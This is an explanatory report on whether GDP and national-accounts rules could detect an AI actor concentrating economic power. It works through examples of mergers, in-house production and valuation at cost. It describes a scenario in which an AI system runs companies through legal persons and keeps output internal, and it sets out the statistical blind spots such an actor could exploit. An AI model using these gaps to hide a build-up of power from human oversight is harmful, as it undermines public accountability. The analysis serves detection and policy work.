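# Can standard economic statistics detect an AI actor concentrating real economic power?

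## What would have to be detected, and what do economic statistics record?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year, without double counting. It is the standard measure of an economy's size and growth. National statistical offices compile it from business surveys, tax returns, customs records and other sources, following an international rulebook called the System of National Accounts (SNA). The UN published the sixth version in 2025, keeping the basic framework of the 2008 edition. GDP is one figure in the national accounts, a large set of tables that also cover income, investment, trade and wealth.

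Researchers who study artificial intelligence have begun to worry that it could put an unusual amount of power into very few hands. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, ranks this among the most pressing problems in the world, but notes high uncertainty about its scope and about what would help. Whether economic statistics would give warning, even if someone owned a large part of the world's productive capacity, depends on what one hopes to detect and what statisticians record.

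### The scenario

Suppose a company owns power stations, a chip plant, data centres, the AI models that run in them, and factories full of robots that the models control. The power stations supply the data centres. The models design the next generation of chips and run the factories, which make more chips, robots and generating equipment. The company sells outsiders just enough to pay for land, ore and the few components it cannot make. Everything else passes between branches of the group at prices head office sets.

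A state, rather than a company, could run the same complex through its ministries, or an AI system could run it through companies, holding bank accounts and signing contracts in their names. In this report, an AI actor is any company or state that directs production largely by means of AI, or any AI system that does so through legal persons.

No actor fits this description yet. The closest case is a supply chain in which a few separately owned companies hold very high shares. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But these companies buy from one another, and each purchase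 leaves an invoice with a price on it, whereas in the scenario most of those invoices would no longer exist.

### Power, size, profit and market value

Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even against resistance. They call concentration extreme when AI lets a single actor or a small group severely disempower the majority of people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Their account of economic power covers two different things. The first is economic size, since a few AI developers may capture most economic value, or one country's economy may far outgrow all others. The second is control over infrastructure on which governments and industries depend, which may let an actor dictate terms to them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on how AI redistributes power in society, includes both when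 it defines economic power as the ability to "allocate or withhold" resources, capital, labour and financial incentives.

Economic power, then, has two parts. The first is command over productive resources, which determines what an actor could build next year. The second is the ability to impose losses on others by withholding supply, which determines what the actor can make them do now. The two often go together, but an actor can have one without the other. A self-sufficient actor that sold to nobody could command enormous resources and have no customer to cut off. A small firm that makes a part nobody else can make commands very few resources but can still stop an industry that depends on it.

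Control of capital can also shift without a change in ownership. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) describes capital as consolidating either when pools of capital grow larger or when decisions about them become more concentrated, for instance when investors delegate more authority to one executive or one AI agent. If a thousand pension funds handed their investment decisions to the same AI agent, the register of owners would not change.

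Sales records are poorly suited to detecting power exercised by withholding goods. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, locates power at the upstream end in countries that have a near-monopoly over refining and exercise it through export licences rather than prices. When a government refuses a licence, there is no transaction to record. Trade does not even dip when customers do what the government wants because it could refuse them a licence.

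Power is relative as well. A LessWrong post, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, focuses mainly on automation, because people lose their leverage when nobody needs their work. On that account, an AI actor could gain power over a population without growing, because a strike would no longer harm it.

Economic power differs from size, profit and market value, though people often use those as stand-ins for it. A supermarket chain may have larger sales than a chip designer, but its customers can easily shop elsewhere. A state water monopoly can run at a loss for decades and still be able to bring a city to a halt. Market value is what investors will pay for a claim on future profits, so an actor with no traded shares has none to observe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant cited the share of the S&P 500 index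 of US shares held by its ten largest companies, now mainly AI companies, as fairly conclusive evidence that centralisation is already happening. That figure is good evidence of what investors expect, but a slump in those companies' share prices would lower it without changing who owns any data centres.

These stand-ins still have some value, because large firms with large profits often do have power. *Artificial Intelligence* cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a firm that dominates its market has the means and the motive to seek political influence, and that its market power and political power then reinforce each other. Attempts to measure AI actors' power directly are at an early stage. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a compound measure but develops only the conceptual framework, which is the first of ten steps in the standard handbook on building such indices.

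### Three routes to one number

The IMF's *Measuring GDP* explains that statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up production, spending or income.

Suppose a country has three companies. A power company buys nothing and sells electricity for 30 to a data-centre company, which sells computing for 80 to an AI developer. The developer also buys data from abroad for 20. It sells its services for 200, of which 60 comes from households at home and 140 from foreign customers. This example ignores taxes.

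| Company | Gross output | Purchased inputs | Value added | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 30 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Data-centre company | 80 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| AI developer | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 310 | 130 | 180 | 70 | 110 |

Gross output is the full value of what each producer makes. The total of 310 overstates what the country produced because it counts the electricity three times: once as electricity, again in the price of the computing, and again in the price of the AI services. Value added avoids this repetition by subtracting from the value of each producer's output the goods and services that the producer buys and uses up in making it. The sum of value added, 180, is GDP measured by the production approach.

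The spending route adds up final purchases, leaving out what companies sell to each other for use in production, and subtracts imports, which again gives 180 (60 plus 140 minus 20). The income route adds the wages and profits that production generates (70 plus 110). The three routes agree by definition, as the OECD notes. Statistical offices draw on different sources for each route and can use this definition to reconcile them.

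When a company buys a robot that it will use for years, statisticians count the purchase as investment, a form of final spending, and don't subtract it as an input. They also make no deduction for wear, which is why GDP is called "gross". The UN's *Introduction*, a draft of the first chapter of the 2025 SNA, calls net measures, which do deduct wear, conceptually superior and encourages countries to publish both. The difference between gross and net measures could be large for an actor whose chips go out of date quickly.

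GDP includes some of what producers make and keep for themselves. In the IMF's example, a baker's loaf adds to GDP when a customer buys it but not when the baker's family eats it. That exclusion mostly affects households, whose unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare statisticians leave out. For businesses, the UN's draft chapter on production includes in GDP goods that a producer keeps for its own investment, as well as "knowledge-capturing products" such as computer programs. If a company builds its own robots and writes its own software, they therefore count toward GDP even if it never sells them. Statisticians record an internal transaction, as though the company had supplied itself, and estimate its value.

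### Why the accounts rest on prices

Steel, legal advice and computing time have no common unit except money, so statisticians need a price for each, which they take from actual sales where they can. The accounts therefore contain exchange values, the amounts for which things change hands or could change hands. The UN's draft chapter on accounting rules states explicitly that they are not meant to measure the utility of anything.

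Sales are also useful to statisticians because a sale between two separate parties should appear in both their accounts. Statisticians can follow a product from maker to user, and if a buyer reports spending 80 on computing while the seller reports receiving 50, they know that something is wrong.

A market price, in this system, is the amount that a willing buyer pays a willing seller when the two are independent and act only on commercial considerations. The system explicitly allows the seller to be a monopolist and the market to consist of a single transaction, so a market price does not require competition. The accounts can therefore reflect power only through what people actually paid. If the only supplier of a vital service doubles its price and its customers keep buying the same amount, statisticians record twice the value at current prices, though they use price indices to separate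 such increases from real growth. If the same supplier charges almost nothing, they record almost no value, even though its customers depend on it just as much.

In the scenario there is often no sale to observe and no second set of accounts. Under the rulebook, statisticians then look for the price of something similar or, if they find none, value output at its production cost. For transactions between companies in the same group, they often accept the transfer prices the group has chosen.

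### Who produced it, and where

National accounts attribute all output to institutional units. The UN's draft chapter on residence and units defines an institutional unit as an entity that can own assets, incur liabilities and enter into transactions in its own right, and for which a full set of accounts exists or could sensibly exist. Households, companies, non-profit bodies and government units qualify. An AI system does not, because it cannot own property or be held legally responsible, but any company through which it works does.

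The rules on production likewise require some unit to take responsibility for the process and own the resulting goods. They exclude natural processes without any human involvement or direction, such as the growth of wild fish in international waters. On any ordinary reading, the output of a factory without workers would still count as production, because the company that owns the factory is responsible for it. If AI systems ever ran production that no legal person owned, statisticians would have no unit to assign the output to.

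For a large AI actor, the treatment of corporate groups matters more. Each company in a group counts as a separate institutional unit, even when another company owns all of it. Information on whole groups may be desirable for certain purposes, but the stated reasons for the rule are practical: subsidiaries must keep their own accounts by law, while groups are often ill-defined, change with every merger, and can be too large and varied to treat as one unit.

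Each unit is also resident in one country, generally the one where it has its centre of predominant economic interest. A subsidiary belongs to the economy where it is located, even if its head office is elsewhere. An actor with headquarters in California, data centres in Norway and factories in Mexico would add to three countries' GDP. Within each country, statisticians would group its subsidiaries with unrelated firms in the same industry, and the tables would not list the actor by name.

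The accounts include some information about control. Statisticians can separate foreign-controlled companies from the rest because policymakers may wish to observe the parts of the economy that are open to influence from abroad, which is close to the concern here. The 2025 edition adds a category for companies that belong to domestic multinationals. But each category combines many groups, so a rise in either could mean that one owner had grown very large or that many had each grown a little.

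### What GDP was for

Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, warned in the 1934 report to Congress that one can hardly judge how well off a nation is from its national income (quoted in International Panel on Social Progress [IPSP], 2026). Compilers of national accounts have repeated the warning ever since, but this has had little effect on how people use the number.

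Kuznets's warning was about welfare, but it also applies to power. Two countries can have the same GDP even if a million firms produce it in one and a single owner produces it in the other. The UN's draft *Introduction* lists what the accounts are for: monitoring the economy, macroeconomic analysis and forecasting, and comparisons between countries, which help determine matters such as eligibility for loans and contributions to international organisations. The list does not include finding out who could coerce whom, so it would be a little unfair to fault GDP for failing at that. But it is fair to ask whether figures that statistical offices compile for other reasons would still reveal an AI actor concentrating power.

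### Three tests

That question breaks into three, and a statistic has to pass all of them to be of use as a warning.

To count as recorded here, an activity must enter the figures at a value that bears some relation to what the actor can do. Under the rules on own use, output can be part of GDP in principle, but its recorded value may depend on an estimate because there is no sale to base it on.

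Attribution means that a reader of the figures could connect the activity with the actor. The concepts allow this, since the accounts could in principle cover a single institutional unit, as the UN's System of National Accounts points out. In practice, company books follow different conventions from the national accounts, and confidentiality restricts what statistical offices can do with data on individual firms. An office may hold returns from all of an actor's subsidiaries in its country but publish only the total for an industry.

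Timing matters because the figures must come out while they can still make a difference. Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration as the kind that others can no longer contest or reverse, so the figures would have to appear before that point. Many countries publish GDP every quarter, but many of the detailed accounts and balance sheets appear no more than once a year, and an actor able to outgrow the rest of the world could pass that point between releases. The rules for compiling the statistics change even more slowly. According to a presentation by the UN (2025), the target date for countries to adopt the 2025 SNA is 2029–30, so its new line for home-grown multinationals may not appear in many countries' tables before then.

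## Does value added disappear when one owner makes everything in-house?

Value added does not disappear as long as someone outside the company eventually buys the final product. When a company takes over its suppliers, the sales between them disappear, but GDP counts only the value added at each stage. The statistics can miss value added when the owner never sells the output.

### Three companies become one

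Suppose company X mines and refines materials, which it sells to company Y for 40. Y turns the materials into computing, which it sells to company Z for 100. Z uses the computing to make robots, which it sells for 180. The companies buy nothing else. Then one owner merges all three.

| | Gross output | Purchased inputs | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (materials) | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Y (computing) | 100 | 40 | 60 |
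| Z (robots) | 180 | 100 | 80 |
| Total before the merger | 320 | 140 | 180 |
| Merged company | 180 | 0 | 180 |

The same people and machines do the same work after the merger, and customers still pay 180 for the robots. Since the merged company buys no inputs from other companies, the whole 180 is value added. Gross output falls from 320 to 180 because the sales of 40 and 100 no longer take place.

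GDP is unchanged, but statisticians can no longer see how the robots are made. Their input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other, no longer include the 40 of materials going into computing or the 100 of computing going into robots. If the statistical office treats the merged company as a single producer and classifies it by its main product, all 180 of value added will appear under machinery. The computing industry's value added then drops by 60, although the same data centre is running the same programs. Anyone watching that industry for a dominant firm would see only that it had one fewer seller.

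Deliveries between X, Y and Z disappear from gross output completely only when statisticians treat the three as a single producer. If the new owner kept them as separate subsidiaries, they would still invoice each other, and gross output would depend on their internal prices. Even within one company, statisticians can treat plants at different sites as separate producers, called establishments, and record what one delivers to another.

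A merger can also temporarily distort GDP itself. Statistical offices often have little more than sales figures for their early estimates, so they assume that value added is the same fraction of sales as before. Z's value added was 80 on sales of 180. An office that applied this ratio to the merged company would record value added of 80 instead of 180. Because X and Y would no longer have sales of their own, GDP would appear to have fallen by 100. The office would correct the mistake later, when it had data on purchases. Any competent office would notice a merger of three giants, but it might find it harder to keep up with a company that absorbed hundreds of small suppliers over several years.

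### OpenAI's revenue

Even without a merger, a change of accounting method can shift sales totals by billions of dollars. In September 2026 Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI had annualised revenue of $70 billion, which is what it would earn in a year at its recent rate of sales. By OpenAI's own method the figure was about $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the difference to sales through partners. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, OpenAI's rival Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The higher figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

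Value added is the same whether a developer records revenue by OpenAI's method or Anthropic's. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, reports in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that before 2026 OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from sales through a cloud provider and did not pay for the computing. For a sale of 100 on those terms, OpenAI's method gives the developer revenue of 20 and no payment to the provider to subtract. Anthropic's method gives it revenue of 100 and a payment of 80 to subtract. If neither company buys anything else, the developer's value added is 20 and the provider's is 80 under both methods. In a ranking by revenue, however, the developer would appear five times as large under Anthropic's method as under OpenAI's.

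Anyone who tracks AI companies by their sales therefore has to know how each one books sales made through partners. Value added avoids this problem, but outsiders can seldom calculate it for a single company because they would need to know everything the company buys.

### What moves inside integrated firms

When American firms own their suppliers, statisticians probably lose less information in practice than the merger example suggests. Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014), in *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, studied American goods producers that own successive stages of a production chain, as the merged company owns X's mine and Y's data centre. Roughly half of the plants at the earlier stage reported no shipments to their firm's own plants further along the chain.

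Ownership still influences where goods go. *How Wide is the Firm Border?*, by the same three economists and a co-author, found that having one more of its own establishments in a zip code increases the volume a firm ships there by the same amount as a 40% reduction in distance. The two results are compatible. A firm may favour its own plants and still sell mostly to others, because it owns only a few of the plants that could use its products.

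Integration would remove few flows of goods from the statistics if AI companies behaved like these firms, but they may not. An ordinary manufacturer has little reason to avoid outside customers, whereas an AI actor might bring production in-house because it feared an export ban or wanted to hide what it was building.

Atalay and colleagues' explanation for their result is also less reassuring than the result. They propose that firms own production chains mainly to share intangible inputs, such as managers' knowledge, rather than to move goods. An AI model is an extreme case of an intangible input. A company that has trained a model to run one factory can copy it to a thousand others, and a survey of plants would record no shipment. If an AI actor's branches mainly supply each other with software, data on goods would miss most of what connects them, with or without a merger.

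### Sold, kept or used up

So far the merged company has sold every robot it makes. Suppose it now doubles its activity, still buying nothing from outside. It can sell the extra output, keep it as equipment, or use it up in its own operations.

| What the company does with its extra capacity | Sales | Investment for its own use | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes more robots and sells them | 360 | 0 | 360 |
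| Makes more robots and keeps them | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| Produces more computing and uses it up | 180 | 0 | 180 |

Extra sales raise value added one for one. The robots that the company keeps should do the same, since they count as investment. The table values them at the price of the robots the company sells, which works only while the company still sells some.

GDP is the same whether or not statisticians record the computing that the company produces and uses up in its own operations. Under the SNA, an establishment's output excludes goods and services that it consumes itself in the course of production. If statisticians did record the computing, they would add it to output and then subtract the same amount as an input. GDP would also be the same if the company bought the computing from a supplier, since the supplier's value added would rise and the company's would fall by the same amount.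 But the supplier's sales would then be recorded somewhere, while computing that the company supplies to itself is not recorded at all.

The output figure then depends on what the computing is for. Computing that helps make a robot contributes to the robot's price if the company sells it, or to its value as equipment if the company keeps it. Research that yields lasting knowledge counts as investment, as do the robots the company keeps. But the company could also use its models to plan acquisitions, find out which suppliers are close to bankruptcy, or prepare its case against a regulator. None of this is a product that the company sells or keeps, so it could increase a hundredfold and the company's value added would still be 180.

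Even if the national accounts missed the company's use of its data centres, they should record the data centres as investment when the company builds them. An unexplained build-up of equipment would then be the main clue that internal use was growing. The reliability of that clue depends on how well the accounts record equipment that companies build for themselves, and there is evidence on this from the cloud industry.

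### Servers that cloud companies build for themselves

*The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2021) examines why official US figures for investment in IT equipment remained sluggish between 2010 and 2015, while capital spending by the largest cloud companies grew by 21% a year and reached roughly $50 billion a year. As shares of GDP, the two series had moved fairly closely together until about 2009.

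Part of the explanation may be that cloud companies keep their servers busier than their customers did, so the economy needs fewer servers. Byrne and colleagues also suspected that the companies were building their own servers and that statisticians were not counting them. Google, for example, had reportedly built computing and network equipment from components it bought.

The input-output tables supported this suspicion. In 2015, IT service industries used $58.6 billion of products from computer and electronics manufacturers as inputs, but the tables showed these industries selling no finished electronics made from them. Most likely, the companies built equipment from these products and kept it.

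If a cloud company sells services for 100 and buys finished servers for 30, statisticians count the servers as investment and don't subtract their cost from sales, so the company's value added is 100. If it instead buys parts for 30 and builds the servers itself, statisticians should add the value of the servers to its output and subtract the cost of the parts. With the servers valued at 30, value added is again 100. But if statisticians miss the servers, they subtract the parts from sales alone and get 70, even though the company has gained the same equipment.

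Byrne and colleagues assumed that the missing equipment was worth the same as its components, which they considered conservative because personal computers sell for roughly four times the value of their electronic parts. On that assumption, official figures for 2015 left out about $58 billion of investment, or 0.32% of GDP, although a footnote in the same chapter gives $117 billion. Including the equipment would have raised annual growth in nominal IT equipment investment by about two percentage points between 2007 and 2015, but annual nominal GDP growth by only 0.03 points.

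An error of this size is negligible for most users of GDP. It is more worrying for detecting an AI actor, because the missing item was computing equipment and its owners included some of the world's largest technology companies. But the estimate is a decade old and was inferred from industry tables rather than from inspecting data centres, so it cannot show how much the US accounts miss today.

The economists found the gap by comparing official investment with the companies' published capital spending and by seeing components arrive from other manufacturers. An actor that published no accounts and made its own chips would provide neither clue. In the example, if the merged company kept all its robots and statisticians missed them, its value added by the production approach would be zero. Adding up incomes would still capture any wages it paid, so the two approaches would give different totals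 and someone might investigate. But the difference would be small, because a company staffed mostly by robots would pay very little in wages.

### How AI companies divide their computing

The three uses of output correspond roughly to three uses of computing at an AI company. The company sells some to customers, who pay for answers from its models. It uses some for research and for training new models, which normally count as investment. Some models may not qualify as fixed assets, though, because an asset must usually be in use for more than a year and developers now replace models so quickly. The rest goes to running models for the company's own purposes.

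Customers receive the smaller part of the computing. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI lists spending of $3 billion on training, $1 billion on other research computing and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models), so inference made up about 31% of the total. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI counts $4.1 billion of training costs as research and development (R&D) and derives $2.7 billion of inference costs from the company's reported profit margin, which puts inference at about 40% of the two combined.

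Anthropic has since published more detail because it wants to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of the expense went to serving customers. Estimates for different years use different methods, so they are weak evidence of a trend in the share used to serve customers. Total spending is certainly rising. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

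Most of the computing at these two companies therefore goes into things they keep. Their sales are a poor measure of this computing. Counting the models they release would not help much either, because Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for only a small share of R&D computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes into experiments and other work that may never lead to a product.

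For now, though, much of this activity shows up in suppliers' records, because AI developers still buy their computing from other companies, as company Z did before the merger. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned hardly any AI computing capacity in 2024, and Anthropic's filing describes about $800 billion in contracts for AI chips. When a developer rents a data centre for research, the landlord records a sale and the rent contributes to the landlord's value added. If the developer owned the data centre and made the chips, those sales would disappear, as Y's did, and statisticians would depend on the developer's own returns to learn that the research was happening.

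None of these figures separates out the computing that companies use to run models for themselves. When an engineer at an AI company has a model write code, the company may well book the cost under R&D, and it could do the same when a model manages a data centre. National accounts treat research as investment but not routine operations, and nobody outside the company can check how it divides the two.

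Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose records that would make this distinction. They want a way to verify that AI companies have slowed their research into more capable models, so each company would log all its workloads and label them as R&D, inference for outsiders, internal inference, monitoring and so on. It would then publish a summary that auditors could check. Their sample disclosure, in which capabilities research takes 66% of computing, is illustrative. The log would count GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour), so it would include computing that a company used internally, even though nobody had paid for it.

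## How is output valued when it is never sold?

When statisticians cannot find a market price for a product, they value it at what it cost to make. Cost is a fair substitute for price when producers compete and technology changes slowly. For an AI actor it can be badly misleading, because recorded output may fall as production costs fall, even if the actor's factories make as many robots as before.

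### Market price first, then cost

*SNA Chapters* (2024), a draft of the 2025 System of National Accounts, says that when a company keeps some of its output, statisticians should value it at the average market price of the same product, provided there are enough sales to give a reliable average.

When there is no market price for a comparable product, national accountants add up the costs of production: purchased inputs, wages, depreciation (the wear and ageing of equipment), taxes on production minus subsidies, and a net return on capital. The return represents what the money tied up in the equipment could have earned elsewhere. The 2025 System of National Accounts also lists the depletion of natural resources and rent on assets such as land.

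Take the merged company again, which buys nothing from outside and whose robots would sell for 180. The example ignores taxes, depletion and rent.

| | Sold | Kept, valued at cost | Kept, after AI cuts the wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 6 |
| Depreciation | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Normal return on capital | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extra profit | 70 | left out | left out |
| Recorded value | 180 | 110 | 56 |

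Customers pay 180 for the robots, which leaves 70 of extra profit, perhaps because no rival makes anything as good. If the company keeps the robots and statisticians find no comparable product on the market, they record 110. So if a company sold some of its robots and then began to keep them all, the recorded value of each robot could drop by 39% with no change in production.

Leaving out the 70 is defensible. The Office for National Statistics' *National Statistician's independent review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) points out that under competition a product's price should equal both its cost, including an appropriate margin, and the benefit buyers expect from it. A producer who charged more would lose customers to a cheaper rival. On that reasoning, 110 is a sensible figure for GDP because it is roughly what the robots would sell for if the company had competitors.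 But the extra 70 is the part of the price that reflects market power, so valuing the robots at cost removes a clue that power is concentrated.

If a state made the same robots for its own use, their recorded value would depend on the edition of the rulebook. The 2008 edition included a return on capital for companies but, by convention, none for governments, central banks or non-profits that serve households, so a ministry's robots would have been valued at 90. The 2025 edition includes a return for these producers too, with exceptions for city parks and historical monuments.

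The size of that return is partly a choice. *Guidelines for estimating the net return to capital for non-market production*, from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, proposed a default for governments of 2% a year plus the country's inflation target. Two respondents to a consultation by the UN Statistics Division opposed including any return. If the company's return of 20 represents 8% on equipment worth 250, a government using that default with an inflation target of 2% would add only 4%, or 10, and its robots would count for 100. Anyone comparing an AI company with a state that does the same work would have to correct for this difference.

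### When AI makes production cheaper

Suppose AI takes over most of the work and the wage bill falls from 60 to 6. The company makes the same robots and could still sell them for 180, but if it keeps them and statisticians value them at cost, they count for 56.

The fall would be smaller if AI required more computing, and another 54 a year in depreciation and return on data centres would cancel it out. But companies usually replace workers with AI to save money, and the recorded value of the output they keep for their own use falls by the amount they save.

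Nor is 56 the lowest the figure could go. So far depreciation and the return on capital have stayed at 50 between them, because the value of the company's equipment has not changed. If that equipment consists of robots the company built itself, statisticians should in time value it at the new, lower cost as well. Let V be the recorded value of a year's robots and W the wage bill. If depreciation and return shrink in proportion to V, then:

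V = W + 50 × (V ÷ 110)

This gives V = 1.83 × W. With wages of 60, V is 110, as before. With wages of 6, V eventually falls to 11. When robots build robots without outside inputs, valuation at cost makes recorded output a fixed multiple of the pay of the few remaining workers. In practice, payments for land, ore and bought components would keep the figure higher, as would depletion of the company's own mines. The figure would also be higher if another company sold similar robots, because statisticians could then use that company's price.

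All of this concerns value at current prices, but the economic growth reported in the news is a change in quantity, which statisticians call volume. They usually calculate volume by dividing current value by a price index, called the deflator. Products that are never sold may have no output prices to put in the index, so statisticians sometimes use input prices instead, such as hourly wages and equipment costs.

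In the example, hourly pay and equipment prices stay the same in the first year. The company simply needs fewer hours of work.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robots made | 100 | 100 |
| Value at cost | 110 | 56 |
| Index of input prices | 100 | 100 |
| Quantity, using input prices | 110 | 56 |
| Index of cost per robot | 100 | 51 |
| Quantity, using cost per robot | 110 | 110 |

With the input price index, measured quantity falls by 49% even though the company made 100 robots both times. An index of the cost per robot also falls by 49%, so dividing by it leaves the quantity unchanged. A true output price index would do the same. If the new robots were twice as useful as the old ones, that index should be half as high, at about 25, and measured quantity would double to 220.

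A deflator based on output therefore solves much of the problem, but someone has to count the robots and judge their quality. A statistical office could not do this with only the company's wage and equipment bills.

### Software, research and AI models

Robots can at least be counted. AI companies mostly keep things that are harder to count: programs, research results, data and trained models.

The 2025 edition explicitly classifies AI systems as computer software. Statisticians value in-house software at an estimated price, or at cost if they cannot estimate one. Slides by Strassner of the IMF describe a separate line for AI under software, which would let countries distinguish AI from other programs "when analytically useful to do so". Adding this line does not change how statisticians value AI.

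Under the committee's draft, the value of research should depend on the economic benefits it is expected to bring. But if statisticians cannot observe a market value directly, they may use the cost, including the cost of research that failed. Suppose two developers each spend 1,000 on research for a new model. Valued at cost, each has invested 1,000, even if one gets a model that can run a chip plant and the other gets a model that nobody wants to use.

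The rulebook treats the search for oil and minerals similarly, valuing it by the resources that went into it rather than by what it found. A company that spends 100 on drilling and finds an enormous oilfield has produced an exploration asset worth 100. The oilfield itself can enter the balance sheet separately as a natural resource, but a discovery about how to train better models has no such second entry unless someone buys it.

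Valuation at cost also makes a model's recorded value depend on who owns the computers. Suppose a developer pays its own staff 20 and rents computing for 100, of which 40 is the supplier's profit above a normal return. The model is recorded at 120. If the developer owned the same data centre, it would count only depreciation, running costs and a normal return, which come to 60, and the model would be recorded at 80. AI developers now rent much of their computing, so their suppliers' extra profits raise the recorded value of models. Bringing the computing in-house would remove those profits from the figures.

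Copies of an AI model are an extreme case because they cost almost nothing to make. Each copy would have a price if the company sold it. But if the company installs copies in a thousand of its own factories, valuing them at cost adds almost nothing to measured output, even though the company can now do a thousand times as much with the model.

### Data

The 2025 edition's larger change is to treat data as something people produce and to count it as an asset, alongside the databases that hold it. A draft handbook from the UN Statistics Division defines data as information that someone produces by observing phenomena and recording them digitally, and that brings an economic benefit when used in production. The phenomena themselves, such as what a driver does at a junction or how a machine vibrates before it fails, are inputs that nobody produced.

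When companies sell data, statisticians should use the market price, which includes the value of the information. But the IMF notes that companies produce most data for their own use, and the method for valuing this data is again to add up costs. Singh (2025) lists these costs: planning what to collect, gaining access to it, recording, storing, cleaning and analysing it, and using equipment, including a return on capital. A company whose robots record everything they see would add up the costs of sensor wear, storage and processing. The recordings would have the same value in the accounts even if no other company in the world had any like them.

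The recommendation is to count all in-house data as investment. Some of it goes out of date within a year, too soon to qualify as an asset under the usual rule, but companies could hardly separate it from the rest. A model that is obsolete after ten months might therefore not count as an asset, while the data a company gathered to train it would.

The new rules will probably make more of an AI actor's activity visible, since they count spending that statisticians previously left out or treated as a running cost. The UN Statistics Division expects that the changes to data and to valuation at cost may have a significant effect on GDP. Recorded investment could therefore jump in the year a country adopts the rules, regardless of what its companies are doing, which would make sudden growth harder to identify.

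Treating AI as a distinct asset will not settle what it is worth. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz welcome this new status but worry more about the unresolved problem of how to value investment in AI, the inputs it uses and the output it makes possible. Coverage of AI services is also thin. The UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* records one respondent's objection that the chapter on digitalisation did not explain these services. The proposed remedy was to add five words to a paragraph on cloud computing.

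### When output equalled input by convention

Governments have faced the same difficulty with public services for decades. A state school charges nothing, so there is no price to multiply by the number of lessons. Public services make up around 20% of GDP in Britain, and for a long time statisticians assumed that their output grew at the same rate as their inputs. If a country hired 5% more teachers and bought 5% more books, it recorded 5% more education.

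*Progress in implementing the Atkinson review recommendations* (Patterson, 2009) lists three consequences of this convention. Measured productivity never changes. Extra spending always appears to justify itself, because it raises measured output by the same amount. And when technology cuts the cost of a service, measured output falls even if the public receives as much as before. The company's robots are an example of this last effect.

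A 1993 revision of the SNA proposed instead counting what public services do. Britain began including such counts in its national accounts in 1998 (Iorwerth, 2006, *How to Measure Government Productivity*). The early results were so implausible that they threatened the credibility of the accounts, according to Richard Heys, writing for the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence, a British research centre. In December 2003 the head of Britain's statistical service asked the economist Tony Atkinson to review the whole subject.

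The Atkinson Review, which reported in January 2005, had two main principles. Statisticians should measure government output as far as possible in the way they measure market output, and they should adjust it for quality. For a hospital, quality means the hospital's own contribution to how patients fare, excluding the effects of better diets or warmer winters. *Measurement of UK government output and productivity for the national accounts* (Atkinson, 2005) presented specific proposals for health, education, public order and social protection.

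The usual method counts each activity and weights it by its cost. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistical office, gives the example of a hospital that performs 90 knee replacements at a cost of 10 each and treats 5 patients with respiratory disease at 15 each. The next year it performs 50 knee replacements and treats 20 respiratory patients. At the first year's costs, output falls from 975 to 800, or by 17.9%. But respiratory treatment costs 20 in the second year, and at that year's costs output falls from 1,000 to 900, or by 10%. Both figures are valid, but the choice of weights can matter a great deal when the mix of activities changes quickly, and an AI actor's mix would probably change faster than a hospital's.

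By 2009, Patterson reports, Britain measured about 65% of government output at least partly by direct counts. The improvements that followed the review added an estimated 5.1 percentage points to the measured growth of government output between 1995 and 2005. The old convention had missed that growth in a sector whose technology changes slowly compared with AI.

Statisticians could do this because the services belonged to the government. Schools and hospitals already kept records of pupils and patients, and the ONS tries to use only data that departments should already need to manage their services. An AI company presumably also knows how many robots it has built and how many hours its chips have run, but a statistical office would need legal power to demand those figures and a way to check them.

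### Objections to counting

The main objection to direct counts is that they ignore quality. The ONS's 2025 review gives the example of a factory that makes one good brick in one period and two broken bricks in the next. The number of bricks doubles, but output falls to zero because nobody would pay for the broken ones. A market price would reflect this, but a hospital has no such price, so two failed operations would count for more than one successful one unless someone corrected the count for quality.

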